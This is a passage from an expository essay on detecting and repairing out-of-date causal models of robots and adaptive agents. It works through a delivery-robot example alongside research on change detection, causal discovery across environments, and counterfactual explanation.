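| Keep the cleaning and switch off the timer | long way | short corridor | short corridor |

Ordinary events can sometimes test a causal explanation. On a public holiday, for example, the cleaners may stay at home while the timer keeps running. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) quotes Pearl's suggestion that methods for discovering causes may work best in long studies "under slightly varying conditions". The variation destroys accidental independencies between variables and preserves those that come from the causal structure.

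But a rare exception is easy to miss. If the timer and the cleaning differ on one day in fifty, the old model is still right 98% of the time, and an alarm set to go off at a 5% error rate will stay silent.

Prediction errors can also rise when no explanation has become false. Suppose a forecast for the original building ignores the schedule and always predicts the short corridor. If cleaning goes from one day in five to four days in five, the forecast's accuracy drops from 80% to 20%, although every equation in the causal model still holds.

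Monitoring prediction errors is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and catches many changes, but it can't confirm that the explanations are still true. To confirm that, someone has to intervene or deliberately vary conditions that normally occur together, starting with those that appear in the explanations.

### Do mechanisms change one at a time?

Replacing one equation is enough after the refit only because the other equations still hold. Schölkopf and colleagues base this kind of reuse on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, under which changing one mechanism doesn't change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. They use the first of these claims to derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that small changes in the data usually come from changes in only some of the mechanisms.

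Weather stations in Austria and Switzerland, for example, are at different altitudes, but altitude affects average temperature in much the same way in both countries. A model that starts with altitude and predicts temperature from it therefore needs only a new distribution of altitudes to move from one country to the other. A model that starts with temperature and infers altitude may need both a new distribution of temperatures and a new rule for inferring altitude from them.

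The same happens with the cleaning and the spills. When cleaning becomes more frequent, only the share of cleaning days changes in a model that runs from cause to effect. In a model that runs from the corridor back to the cleaning, two numbers change. The share of days with a closed corridor rises from 28% to 82%, and the probability of cleaning when the corridor is closed rises from 71% to 98%.

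*Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) uses this difference to learn the direction of causal arrows. Its method counts how many parts of each candidate model change between environments. Given enough environments with sparse changes, the true graph has the lowest count with high probability. According to *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024), sparse changes are also a main reason causal models are efficient, since a non-causal model has to be retrained as a whole.

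*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) explains why we should expect separate changes. In its example, a child places a ball on a track, and a device measures the ball's speed. An older child tends to place the ball higher, which changes the starting positions but not how the speed depends on them. To change the speeds without changing what one can infer about the starting position from a given speed, one would have to alter both the child's behaviour and the measuring device in ways that happen to match, which is possible but contrived.

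This is a good argument for physically separate parts, since rewiring a lamp doesn't move a fire door. But it doesn't show how often real changes are sparse, and methods that assume sparsity can't show that either. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) builds the hypothesis in as a prior, an assumption made before looking at the data, by giving each mechanism a small expected probability of changing in a new setting.

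Whether a change is sparse also depends on which variables the model contains. A power cut might turn off the lamp, release the fire door and stop the lift. In a model without a variable for the power supply, several equations would fail at once. If the model has that variable, the power cut changes one background value and every equation still holds.

### Agents that adapt

The assumption is least safe for agents that learn from their surroundings. Suppose the delivery robot retrains every night to make its deliveries faster. Checking whether the short corridor is open adds a 1-minute detour, and taking the corridor saves 3 minutes, not counting the detour. If the corridor is open on a fraction p of days, checking it saves 3p − 1 minutes on average.

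With cleaning on one day in five, p is 0.8 and the robot gains 1.4 minutes by checking. If cleaning increases to four days in five, p falls to 0.2 and checking loses the robot 0.4 minutes. It therefore learns to go the long way round without checking, so R = O becomes R = 0. "Had the corridor been open, I would have taken it" is now false, although nobody altered the building or reprogrammed the robot. The more frequent cleaning left every equation unchanged until the robot's policy changed.

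Other agents cause the same difficulty, because they may change their behaviour when engineers change one of the robot's mechanisms. For example, if engineers make the robot brake earlier for pedestrians, people may learn that they can step in front of it.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) makes such responses part of the causal graph. It adds a "mechanism variable" for each variable, which represents the rule that produces that variable's value. Arrows can run from other mechanism variables to an agent's decision rule. For the delivery robot, one arrow would run from the frequency of cleaning to the policy, so the model could represent a claim such as "had cleaning stayed rare, the robot would still be checking the corridor".

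The arrows depend on assumptions about how agents choose their rules, which *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) calls rationality assumptions. These can be wrong, as with the maze agent that followed the floor instead of the pill. It had not learned the rule a rational agent would choose in mazes where the floor and the pill vary separately.

An agent's adaptation can also reveal what it values. *Discovering Agents* (2022) proposes a test for whether an agent values a variable for its own sake. The experimenter stops everything that depends directly on the variable from responding to it, tells the agent, and then changes how the variable gets its value. If the agent still adapts its policy, it values the variable itself. Suppose late parcels lower the delivery robot's customer rating. The experimenter stops lateness from affecting the rating and tells the robot. If the robot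 still adapts when the cause of lateness changes, it values punctuality itself and not just the rating.

### Agents that come and go

In a busy building, the set of agents can change several times in a single run. When a porter with a trolley enters the corridor, the robot's speed gains a new cause, which it loses when he leaves. Such changes violate causal stationarity, the condition that causal relations stay the same throughout. Causal models of tasks over time usually require this condition because they apply the same equations at every step.

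*Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Embodied Systems* (Howard and Kunze, 2024) lets an equation take a set of agents of any size as its input. Each agent has its own causal model, which connects to the larger model through a "socket variable". This variable takes its value from the agent's model when one is connected and from a fixed probability distribution otherwise. The larger model also stores the first and last time steps at which each agent was present. If a porter is present from step 40 to step 55, he belongs to the set only during those steps.

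Howard and Kunze prove that a model updated in this way can remain accurate for the present and for every earlier step, a property they call retrospective causal stationarity. The first model has no earlier steps to represent. Adding an agent doesn't change earlier steps, because the agent contributes nothing to steps before its arrival. When an agent leaves, the program stops extending that agent's last time step.

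The theorem solves a bookkeeping problem. It doesn't predict which agent will arrive next or provide that agent's equations, so if a new kind of robot enters the building, someone still has to find out how it behaves.

Howard and Kunze demonstrate the design with two architectures, one for self-driving cars and one for service robots. In the robot architecture, a force draws each person or robot towards a goal, and other forces keep them apart. *Causal Discovery and Inference for Autonomous-Agent Interactions* (Howard, 2025) reports that a later driving system based on this work performed similarly on quantitative measures to its predecessor, which did not use the design. The later system's advantage is that it can represent more.

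A changing set of agents causes a further problem for counterfactuals, because the stored times come from observation and not from an equation. Suppose the porter left at step 55 because the delivery robot was in his way, and would have stayed if the robot had taken the ramp. In a replay with the robot on the ramp, he will still disappear at step 55 unless the analyst changes the stored time. To get this right, the model needs an equation for why people leave.

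## How a causal model is updated

The builders who refitted the delivery robot's building could have told whoever maintains its causal model. Often nobody passes such news on, and the maintainer has to find the change in the robot's records. The work then has six steps:

1. Notice that the model and the records disagree.
2. Find the mechanism that changed.
3. Re-estimate that mechanism from recent data, keeping the same inputs.
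4. If it still doesn't fit, relearn which variables influence it.
5. If no recorded variable explains the disagreement, add a new one.
6. Confirm the revised model by intervening.

Researchers have tried re-estimation on a real robot, but the systems described below that would add links or variables during a task are still proposals.

### Noticing a mismatch without chasing noise

Suppose that after the refit the timer closes the fire door on two days in five, whether or not there is cleaning, and the robot's log doesn't record the timer. Suppose also that a sensor misreads the corridor on 5% of days, both before and after the refit. The old equation, O = 1 − C, disagrees with the log on 5% of days before the refit, all because of sensor errors, and on 44.6% of days after it.

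The maintainer needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. A simple rule is to raise it after a certain number of mismatches in a row.

| Alarm after | Average wait for a false alarm | Average delay after the refit | Average delay if mismatches rise only to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mismatch | 20 days | 2 days | 10 days |
| 2 in a row | 420 days | 7 days | 110 days |
| 3 in a row | 8,420 days | 19 days | 1,110 days |

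Waiting for three mismatches almost eliminates false alarms and still catches the refit within three weeks. But a change that only doubled the mismatches would go undetected for three years, and the robot would give false explanations throughout.

A cumulative sum test uses the evidence better because it doesn't start again after every match. It keeps a running score that rises with each mismatch and falls with each match, but never below zero. The amount added or subtracted is based on the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the day's result after the suspected change divided by its probability before the change. Here a mismatch adds 2.2 and a match subtracts 0.5, so it takes about four matches to cancel one mismatch. The maintainer still has to choose the score that triggers the alarm, and a lower threshold means more false alarms.

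How low to set it depends on what the alarm does. If it only makes somebody look at the corridor, a false alarm every few weeks is tolerable. If it makes a program rewrite the model, the robot's explanations will change because of a dirty sensor. It therefore makes sense to combine a sensitive alarm with a stricter rule for changing the model. (None of these alarms would catch a timer that runs on exactly the cleaning days.)

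### Finding the mechanism that changed

An alarm doesn't show which equation is wrong. CD-NOD (causal discovery from nonstationary or heterogeneous data) searches for it by treating the date as one more variable. *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* (2019) divides the method into three phases. The first finds which variables are linked and which mechanisms change, the second works out the direction of the links, and the third summarises how the changing mechanisms vary.

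*Causal Discovery with General Non-Linear Relationships Using Non-Linear ICA* (2019) describes the procedure for two variables. The program tests whether each variable is related to the date, both alone and once the other variable is known. If the other variable accounts for the relation, the program removes the link between that variable and the date. It then tests whether the two variables are still related once the date is known, and removes the link between them if they aren't.

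This example includes the cleaning, the corridor and the robot's route, but not the sensor errors. Cleaning happens on one day in five throughout. When the short corridor is open, the robot takes it on 90% of days and goes the long way on the other 10% to collect a second parcel.

| Share of days | Before the refit | After the refit |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 20% | 20% |
| Corridor open | 80% | 60% |
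| Corridor open, on cleaning days | 0% | 60% |
| Corridor open, on other days | 100% | 60% |
| Robot takes the short corridor | 72% | 54% |
| Robot takes the short corridor, on days when it is open | 90% | 90% |

The frequency of cleaning is unrelated to the date, so the program removes the link between them. The route is related to the date, but the relation disappears once the state of the corridor is known, so the program removes that link too. The state of the corridor is still related to the date on both cleaning days and other days. Therefore, the mechanism for the corridor has changed, and the robot's policy has not, although the robot now behaves differently.

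The same tests help determine the direction of the arrows. Cleaning and the date are unrelated overall, but they become related on days when the corridor is closed, because before the refit it closed only for cleaning. This pattern occurs when two variables both influence a third, so the arrow runs from the cleaning to the corridor. If the mechanisms for both the cleaning and the corridor had changed, CD-NOD would instead choose the direction in which the two changes look independent.

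Because the log covers the periods before and after the refit, the graph keeps an arrow from the cleaning to the corridor, even though the refit removed that influence. Only the recent data show that the influence is gone.

A coincidence can also hide a change. If the timer closed the door on one day in five, the corridor would be open on 80% of days both before and after the refit. Discovery methods commonly remove a link as soon as any one test finds no relation, so they would miss the change in the corridor's mechanism.

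Finding no change also doesn't prove that there was none. Fifty days after the refit, the log would contain about 30 days with an open corridor, and the robot would have taken the short route on 27 of them. If its true rate had dropped from 90% to 80%, it would still have a 12% chance of taking the short route at least that often.

CD-NOD was tested on artificial and real-world data. *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023) reports that it was more accurate than earlier methods and detected changes in causal influence between different states of brain function. Causal discovery may be harder with data about agents. *Towards Probabilistic Causal Discovery, Inference & Explanations for Autonomous Drones* (Cannizzaro, Howard and colleagues, 2023) cites recent work in which existing discovery techniques had low precision on such data, because the data were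 limited and the causal relations kept changing.

When several mechanisms have changed, the maintainer may want to know how much each one matters. Suppose retraining had lowered the robot's rate of using an open corridor from 90% to 80% at the time of the refit. Short routes would then have fallen from 72% to 48%. Putting only the new corridor mechanism into the old model lowers them by 18 percentage points, and adding the new policy lowers them by another 6. If the policy is added first, it accounts for 8 points and the corridor for 16. The Shapley value from game theory, one standard way to divide the change, averages each mechanism's contribution over the possible orders, which gives 17 points for the corridor and 7 for the policy.

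### Re-estimating a mechanism on a real robot

Once the maintainer knows which mechanism changed, the easiest repair is to keep its inputs and re-estimate its parameters. *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Castri, Beraldo and Bellotto, 2026) does this for all the mechanisms at once when a robot moves from simulation to a real building.

A causal graph was first learned from an hour of simulated data in each of two settings, a poster session and a buffet. In that graph, the time and place determine how crowded a spot is, crowds and obstacles slow the robot down, and its speed affects how fast the battery drains. The update keeps this graph and replaces its probability tables with frequencies counted from new observations. The new tables give, for example, the probability of a crowd in a particular corridor during a particular event.

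For the real-world test, 20 volunteers acted out the two events while a wheeled robot recorded their movements for two minutes per event. The robot then had to cross both areas. With an ordinary shortest-path planner, it drove into the crowds and aborted its route after 3 of 9 sections at the poster session and 2 of 6 at the buffet. With the causal planner, which predicted the crowds, it took detours about 60–70% longer than the shortest paths and finished both routes.

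Castri and colleagues also transferred the graph to a simulated airport it had not been learned from, again with two minutes of new data. Over 200 trials per method in each scenario, the causal planner succeeded more often than both the shortest-path planner and one that keeps its distance from people.

These are good results for the whole system, but none of the reported comparisons runs the robot with the old, simulated tables, so they don't show how much the two minutes of data helped. The real-world results also come from short runs, and Castri and colleagues leave tests with many trials to future work. They report that the method cuts deployment time by 98.4%, which matches a comparison of 2 minutes with about 126 minutes for learning everything afresh. Recording both events took 4 minutes in total, so if the 126 minutes also cover both, the reduction is closer to 97%.

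Two minutes of data can fill only part of a table, because counting frequencies gives no estimate for combinations of time and place that didn't occur while the robot was recording. Taking more readings per second doesn't help much, since a person standing in a queue is still there a tenth of a second later. Castri and colleagues took ten readings a second but found that much lower rates already gave satisfactory predictions of crowding.

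The central assumption, which is stated explicitly, is that the graph stays correct. If the model lacked a factor such as battery temperature, or if people deliberately blocked the robot, the graph would have to be relearned during operation, which is also left to future work.

If the maintainer refits the model by keeping the arrow from the cleaning to the corridor and re-estimating the table, the new table gives a 60% chance of an open corridor with or without cleaning. The arrow stays in the graph but has no effect, so explanations from the model no longer cite the cleaning as a cause. They still can't cite the timer that closed the door, because the model has no variable for it. If the timer runs only on cleaning days, re-estimation reproduces the old equation.

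The framework plans routes and doesn't generate explanations. Its tables are enough to predict the effect of an action, but not to answer counterfactual questions about chance events, such as those involving the storeroom doors.

### Adapting the robot without revising its model

In *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* (Liang, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2026), "online causal adaptation" means using a causal model to adjust a robot's velocity as it moves, not updating the model itself. The model predicts whether people would find the robot's movements competent, using features such as its progress towards the goal and how much it turns. When the standard navigation software chooses a movement with a predicted competence below 50%, a program searches for the smallest change of velocity that would raise the prediction above 50%, and the robot moves at the new velocity for one second.

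The model stays the same throughout. It was trained on data from a virtual environment, and Liang and colleagues present reusing it without retraining as an advantage. Their only change was to remove two variables about people that their corridor tests didn't need.

In ten trials of each kind, average predicted competence rose from 25% to 65% at corners and from 74% to 88% around obstacles, but fell from 93% to 81% on straight stretches, where the standard software was already nearly perfect. Part of the rise follows from the design, because the program chooses velocities that the model rates highly. Independent measures also improved around obstacles. At corners, the robot stopped less and made steadier progress, but its path was less efficient.

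The model has no variables for the surroundings, and it sometimes steered the robot towards a wall. Liang and colleagues suggest a safety filter, which would prevent the collision but wouldn't correct the model. They also excluded moments when the model predicted a zero chance of competence, because its tables don't cover those situations. A system that updated its model could treat those moments as a sign that it needed more data.

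### New links and new variables

Cannizzaro and colleagues' mine-surveying drone would need a causal model that can grow. Pilots fly drones into salt mines to measure how much material has been dug out. If the radio signal fails, the drone must return and land on its own. Ventilation can produce sudden wind, and salt dust affects the motors and sensors in ways that are hard to model beforehand.

The proposed program starts with a causal model written by experts and repeats a loop:

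1. Collect new data.
2. Generate altered versions of the current models.
3. Calculate how probable the new data are under each version.
4. Multiply that by the version's previous probability, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. Keep the N most probable versions, and use the best one for now.

One change might add a background variable for the force of a gust and another variable for the sum of this force and that of the propellers. To make the loop fast enough for flight, the researchers plan to ignore delayed effects and assume that all noise is normally distributed. They hope to adapt the model within seconds.

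Such a loop could quickly come to favor a new model, as an example from the delivery robot's building shows. Suppose the program assigns a probability of 99% to the old model and 1% to a version in which something unrelated to cleaning closes the corridor on two days in five. The log then shows an open corridor on a cleaning day. With a 5% sensor error, the probability of that observation is 5% under the old model and 59% under the new version. The new version's probability rises to 11%, and a second such day in a row raises it to 58%. However, two sensor errors in a row would have the same effect.

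The difficult part is generating the altered versions of the model, and the published outline doesn't explain how to do it. A program can't choose a model with a fire-door timer unless something proposes a timer, or at least an unnamed cause. An unnamed cause would improve the predictions, but "something closed the corridor" explains little until somebody identifies the cause.

Cannizzaro and colleagues also propose explaining outcomes after the flight. A program would infer the background variables from what happened, simulate alternatives, and look for the variable most likely to have been both necessary and sufficient for the outcome. They planned to test the whole framework in a simulated mine, in a mock mine in an indoor flight laboratory, and on data from a working salt mine. In some simulated missions, they would deliberately cause a failure and check whether the explanation identified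 it. The 2023 paper reports no results from these tests.

Two years later, Cannizzaro's thesis, *Causal Artificial Intelligence for Robust Robot Reasoning under Uncertainty* (2025), continued part of this programme. The contributions listed in its abstract include planning with hidden common causes, a causal system for handling objects, and a method for explaining a robot's behaviour afterwards, but not adapting a causal model during a mission.

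In *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence*, Yu and Inamura (2026) make the more ambitious proposal that the agent revise its causal model for as long as it operates. They give the model a time index and define an operator, Φ, that uses the history so far to update the model's equations, the probabilities of its background variables, and the agent's policy. They suggest measures for evaluating such a system but report no experiments.

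The concrete version of Φ does less than the general definition describes. After each step, the agent infers the background noise from what happened, simulates another action with the same noise, and calculates a discrepancy with two parts. The first is the difference between the actual and reconstructed next states. The second is the difference between the noise it originally inferred and the noise it would infer from the model's simulated outcome. The agent then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the discrepancy.

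This procedure changes numbers in equations whose general form is already chosen. The set of variables has no time index, so the procedure can't add a timer. It also can't settle the storeroom puzzle, where one model says the coin sets both locks alike and the other says it unlocks only one door. Each model can infer the coin from the door that the robot tried, reconstruct the result and recover the same coin from its simulation of the other door. Both therefore have a discrepancy of zero every night, although they predict different results for the other door. Yu and Inamura list the balance between stability and continual revision as an open problem.

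### When every model an agent believes is wrong

The drone's loop compares models it has already generated. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies what happens when an observation contradicts every model an agent considers possible.

Their agent has a probability for each complete set of structural equations. It intervenes on some variables and observes others. If μ(M) is the probability of model M before an observation o, and π(M, o) is the chance that M would produce o, the new probability is

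μ(M) π(M, o) / Σ μ(M′) π(M′, o),

where the sum runs over all the models the agent is considering. This is the ordinary rule for updating probabilities. It fails when every model under consideration gives the observation zero probability, because it then divides by zero.

For such cases, the theory gives the agent a second set of beliefs in advance, a third in case those fail, and so on. Formally, it uses a conditional probability system, which specifies beliefs for every set of models that might remain possible. In one example, a colonial governor offers a bounty for dead cobras. In his only model, people hunt snakes and the population falls. In fact, people breed snakes for the bounty, some escape, and the population grows. His model can't explain this, so he turns to models that can, adopts the correct one and withdraws the bounty.

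The governor recovers because the correct model was in his fallback beliefs. The theory describes an orderly way to replace one set of models with another, but it doesn't explain how an agent comes up with a model it has never considered. Halpern and colleagues interpret the fallback beliefs as an outside analyst's description of how the agent would react, not as ideas the agent already has in mind.

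False beliefs can also last forever. In another example, a tribe performs a ritual before every dawn because its members believe the sun wouldn't rise otherwise. The sun rises every day, as their model predicts, and they never test the belief by skipping the ritual. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, in which the best action given the agent's beliefs produces no evidence that would change those beliefs. A delivery robot that never goes near the short corridor because it believes the corridor is always closed is also in a steady state.

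When outcomes depend on chance, an agent's beliefs may never settle. Suppose an agent can go left or right. It believes that one direction works 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which one. In fact, both work 50% of the time. If it keeps going right, it succeeds about half the time and comes to believe that left is better, so it switches. The same thing then happens on the left, so it switches back, and this repeats forever. The agent's explanations of its choices would keep changing even though nothing else had changed.

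Each result is possible under both theories, so the fallback beliefs are never used. Checking each theory against all the results together would reveal the problem, because neither theory fits the results from both directions. A program that ranks candidate models should therefore also check whether the best one fits well enough.

In a deterministic setting, the agent's beliefs and actions always eventually stop changing if its fallback beliefs include the true model, but the agent may end up with a false belief, like the tribe's. Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent that suspects its models are incomplete and assigns a value to being surprised. It tries unfamiliar actions mainly when the familiar ones look poor.

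The theory assumes that the true equations never change, so it models an agent that was wrong from the start, not one whose knowledge went out of date. After the refit, a year of old records in which the corridor closed on exactly the cleaning days would therefore count heavily against the new, correct model. The maintainer has to discount those records or include a date of change in the model.

### Confirming the repair

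Breaking out of a false steady state requires an action that looks pointless under the current model, such as skipping the ritual. For the same reason, the maintainer should test a revised model in cases where its predictions differ from the old model's.

Cancelling the cleaning is such a test. If cleaning is cancelled on six days and the rate of sensor errors stays the same, the old model gives a 74% chance that the sensor reports an open corridor on all six days, and the timer model gives 4%. It is best to choose the six days at random from those with scheduled cleaning, because a manager might otherwise cancel only on days when the timer is off.

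Interventions take more effort than observations, so an agent can reasonably save them for cases of doubt. Cannizzaro and colleagues describe earlier work by Castri and others in which the agent intervenes only if successive models learned from observation differ. But this method would also miss the timer that runs on exactly the cleaning days.

### Updating a simulator instead

A team that already has a simulator might prefer not to maintain a separate causal model. CEMA, for example, answers each question by running and comparing simulations. After the refit, somebody adds the fire door and its timer to the simulated building, and every later explanation accounts for them.

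A simulator's greatest advantage is in updating the agent's half of the causal model. If the simulator runs the same control software as the robot, installing a retrained policy there updates that half immediately, and nobody has to work out what the new policy does. Other people also use the simulator for testing and planning, so they have their own reasons to keep it accurate and more chances to notice mistakes.

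But a simulator is a causal model too, so somebody still has to discover the door. Adjusting the simulator until its totals match the observed ones may even hide a wrong cause. If an engineer sees that the corridor is closed on 40% of days and raises the simulated frequency of cleaning to 40%, the simulator will produce the right number of late parcels, but with cleaning as the cause of all of them.

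Castri and colleagues combine the two approaches by taking the graph from simulation and the numbers from the real building. This works well when the simulator has the right causes but the wrong frequencies. After the refit, however, the simulator's causes would be wrong.

### What a robust agent must have learned

An agent that copes with changes by itself might already have a causal model that somebody could read out. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that, under certain conditions, such an agent must have learned one. They measure performance by regret, the difference between the reward the agent can expect and the reward it could expect from the best possible decision. The theorem requires that:

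- the agent makes a single decision, which doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its reward;
- the best decision depends on what the environment is like;
- the agent has low regret under every "local" intervention on the environment's variables, and under every random mixture of them. Such an intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, for example by locking the corridor;
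- the agent knows which intervention has taken place.

The reward function and the agent's decisions under all these interventions are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal graph, with its probabilities, of all the variables that influence the reward. The reconstruction is exact if the agent has zero regret. When the regret is small, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to it, and the graph may lack weak causal links. The theorem holds for almost all environments, and the only exceptions are those where the numbers happen to cancel out exactly.

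The proof relies on finding the mixtures of interventions at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the delivery robot must choose a route before it can see anything. It gets a reward of 10 for arriving on time, 6 for arriving late by the long way, and 0 for getting stuck at a closed corridor. It should take the short corridor if the chance that it is open is above 60%. An experimenter who knows the rewards but not the original building tells the robot that somebody will lock the corridor with probability q, and raises q until the robot switches to the long way.

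| What else the experimenter does | Robot changes its mind at | Implied chance that the corridor is open without the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | q = 25% | 0.6/0.75 = 80% |
| Cancels the cleaning | q = 40% | 0.6/0.6 = 100% |
| Switches off the warning lamp | q = 25% | 0.6/0.75 = 80% |

The experimenter has learned from the robot's choices alone that cleaning affects the corridor and the lamp doesn't. If the robot's regret could be as high as 0.5, the robot might switch its choice a little too early or too late, so the 80% in the first row could be anything from 73% to 87%. Halving the maximum regret would halve that margin of error.

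Richens and Everitt tested the reconstruction on 1,000 small simulated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret. They think the result means people could extract an interpretable causal model from any sufficiently capable and robust controller, and they call for efficient ways to do it.

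### Could such a model explain the agent?

The theorem is of limited use for explaining an agent's actions. The reconstructed model describes the environment as the agent's choices reflect it. It predicts the effects of interventions but doesn't determine counterfactuals about particular events. Two robots with different beliefs about the storeroom locks would make the same choices under every intervention, so their choices couldn't show which belief each one held.

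The theorem also does not cover the multi-step tasks that make explanations difficult. A robot's movements change where it is and what it can do next, so its decisions affect the parts of the environment that determine its reward. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks, since the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs. Later work in this direction includes *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens, Everitt and two others, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), which concerns robust decisions under uncertainty.

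Reading out a model in this way also takes many questions, and the agent has to understand each description of an intervention. The theorem shows that the agent's decisions contain the information, but it doesn't show where a neural network stores that information or whether it is stored as a causal graph. Richens and Everitt mention more direct evidence from a language model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to match. But that representation describes the current position, and an explanation would also need the mechanisms that change the position.

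The theorem doesn't remove the need for updates either, because it covers changes to variables already in the environment. Richens and Everitt note that adding new variables isn't naturally a change of this kind. A robot may cope perfectly with every change to the cleaning schedule and still know nothing about a timer the builders installed yesterday.

The guarantee also applies only to agents that perform well, but people often ask for an explanation because an agent has performed badly. Asking a failing agent the same questions can still be useful. The maze agent that followed the floor instead of the pill would change direction if told that the floor had changed, but not if told that the pill had moved. Its answers would make a poor model of the maze, but they would explain why it went the wrong way.

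## Which version of the model should answer a question

After the refit, the maintainer of the delivery robot's causal model has two versions. In the old one, cleaning closes the short corridor (O = 1 − C), and in the new one, the timer on the fire door does (O = 1 − T). The maintainer still needs the old version because people keep asking about days before the refit.

### Last week and next week

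Suppose the builders did the work over a weekend. On the Monday before, the cleaners were in, the corridor was closed and the parcel was late. The manager now asks why that parcel was late, and what to change so that next Monday's parcel arrives on time.

| Question | Equation that applies | Effect of cancelling the cleaning | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why was last Monday's parcel late? | O = 1 − C | the corridor would have opened | the cleaning closed the corridor |
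| What should we change for next Monday? | O = 1 − T | none | reprogram the timer |

Both answers are correct, and they don't conflict, because they are about different days.

Advice for next Monday also has to rely on how often the timer closes the door, because that day's background values don't exist yet. De Toni and colleagues similarly prove that advice for rejected loan applicants based on their past background values can't be guaranteed to be the best at a later time unless the world is fully deterministic.

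The right version depends on when the building changed, not on when somebody noticed. Suppose the refit was on 1 March, the robot blamed the cleaning for a late parcel on 10 March, and the maintainer discovered the refit on 20 March. The correct explanation of the delay uses the new equation, although nobody knew it on 10 March. The old equation explains only why the robot blamed the cleaning.

The building and the policy can also come from different dates. Suppose engineers retrained the robot during the same weekend, and it now follows the warning lamp (R = 1 − W).

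| Building | Policy | Question |
|---|---|---|
| old | old | Why did the robot go the long way last Monday? |
| old | new | Would the retrained robot have done better that day? |
| new | old | Would it help to reinstall the old software? |
| new | new | What should we change next? |

On one cleaning day after the refit, the timer leaves the door open. The lamp is on, so the retrained robot goes the long way and the parcel is late. With the old policy (R = O), the robot would have taken the short corridor, so reinstalling the old software would have helped.

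Some combinations have no definite answer. If the manager asks whether last Monday's parcel would have been late in the refitted building, the answer depends on T, and there was no timer that day. If the timer closes the door on two days in five, the old robot would have had a 40% chance of being late, but this is a forecast for a typical day rather than a counterfactual about last Monday.

### When the robot's own picture is out of date

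So far the robot has always known whether the corridor was open. Suppose instead that it relies on a map that a server updates every morning. One night the corridor reopens, but the next morning's update fails, so the robot goes the long way and the parcel is late.

The statement "Had the corridor been open, I would have taken it" is false for that day, because the corridor was open and the robot didn't take it. "Had I believed it open, I would have taken it" is true. To distinguish them, the model needs a separate variable, B, which is 1 if the map shows an open corridor. B equals O if the update arrived, and otherwise keeps its value from the day before. The policy is now R = B. The parcel is on time only if R and O are both 1, because a robot that heads for a closed corridor also loses time.

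| Corridor | Map | Route | Parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | short corridor | on time |
| open | closed | long way | late |
| closed | open | tries the short corridor | late |
| closed | closed | long way | late |

Suppose the corridor really was closed, the map showed it as closed, and the update failed. Opening only the corridor would have changed nothing, because the robot would still have followed its map. Changing only the map entry to "open" would have sent the robot to a closed door. The parcel would have arrived on time only with both changes.

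A model with the single equation R = O can't represent any of this. When a fault in the map update sends the robot on the long route even though the log shows an open corridor, the maintainer might wrongly conclude that the policy has changed and ask for retraining.

In Déletang and colleagues' equations, too, the world affects an agent's action only through the agent's observations and memory. If the memory is a map, anyone can read B from it. If the memory is inside a neural network, an experimenter can change what the robot observes without changing the corridor, and see whether the route changes.

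*Explaining Agent Behaviour via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (Rostamigiv and Khan, 2023) builds this distinction into its rules for rescue drones like the one in Khan's example. A drone may fly to a waypoint unless it *knows* of a thunderstorm there. The storm is present from the start, but the drone drops its plan to visit that waypoint only after the controller's warning.

Their logic requires knowledge to be true, so a drone can be unaware of a storm but can't wrongly believe there is one. Representing the robot that has the old map requires a logic that allows false beliefs.

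### Comparing two occasions

The question "Why the long route on Monday and the short one on Tuesday?" is about two events that both happened, and Miller calls such questions bi-factual. He cites a study in which some intensive-care clinicians who used an AI system for diagnosis wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis.

Let M and u be the causal model and background values on Monday, and M′ and u′ those on Tuesday. The question is then why (M, u) ⊨ φ but (M′, u′) ⊨ ψ, where φ is the long route and ψ the short one. If the model is the same on both days, an answer is a pair of values for the same variables that meets these conditions:

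1. Monday's values are part of a cause of Monday's route.
2. Tuesday's values are part of a cause of Tuesday's route.
3. The two halves have no event in common.
4. No larger pair meets the first three conditions.

In the original building, there are two answers. One is that there was cleaning on Monday but not on Tuesday, and the other is that the corridor was closed on Monday but open on Tuesday. The lamp also differed, so someone who only compared the two log entries would have listed it, but it isn't a cause of the route.

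Miller's general definition allows M and M′ to differ, for example because one is an updated version of the other. Each half of the answer may then include equations as well as values. On a Monday before the refit and a Monday after it, the cleaners are at work and the original policy is in use, but on the second Monday the timer leaves the door open.

| | Before the refit | After the refit |
|---|---|---|
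| Route | long | short |
| Equation | O = 1 − C | O = 1 − T |
| Value | C = 1 | T = 0 |

In words, the answer is "Cleaning used to close the corridor. Now a timer does, and today it left the door open." The answer omits the policy, R = O, because it is the same on both days. It must include the change of mechanism because the cleaners were at work on both days.

One can check such an answer by exchanging the differences. With the new equation and T = 0, the robot takes the short corridor on the earlier Monday, and with the old equation and C = 1, it goes the long way on the later Monday. Miller proves that this works whenever the set of differences exchanged is complete and consistent.

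The definition also covers outcomes that stay the same when someone expected them to change. Suppose the manager asks why parcels are still late even though the cleaners now leave the corridor open. The answer is again that the equation has changed, this time with T = 1.

### The listener has a model too

The maintainer has one model of the building, the robot may act on another, and the person asking the question has a third. What counts as an explanation depends on the asker's model.

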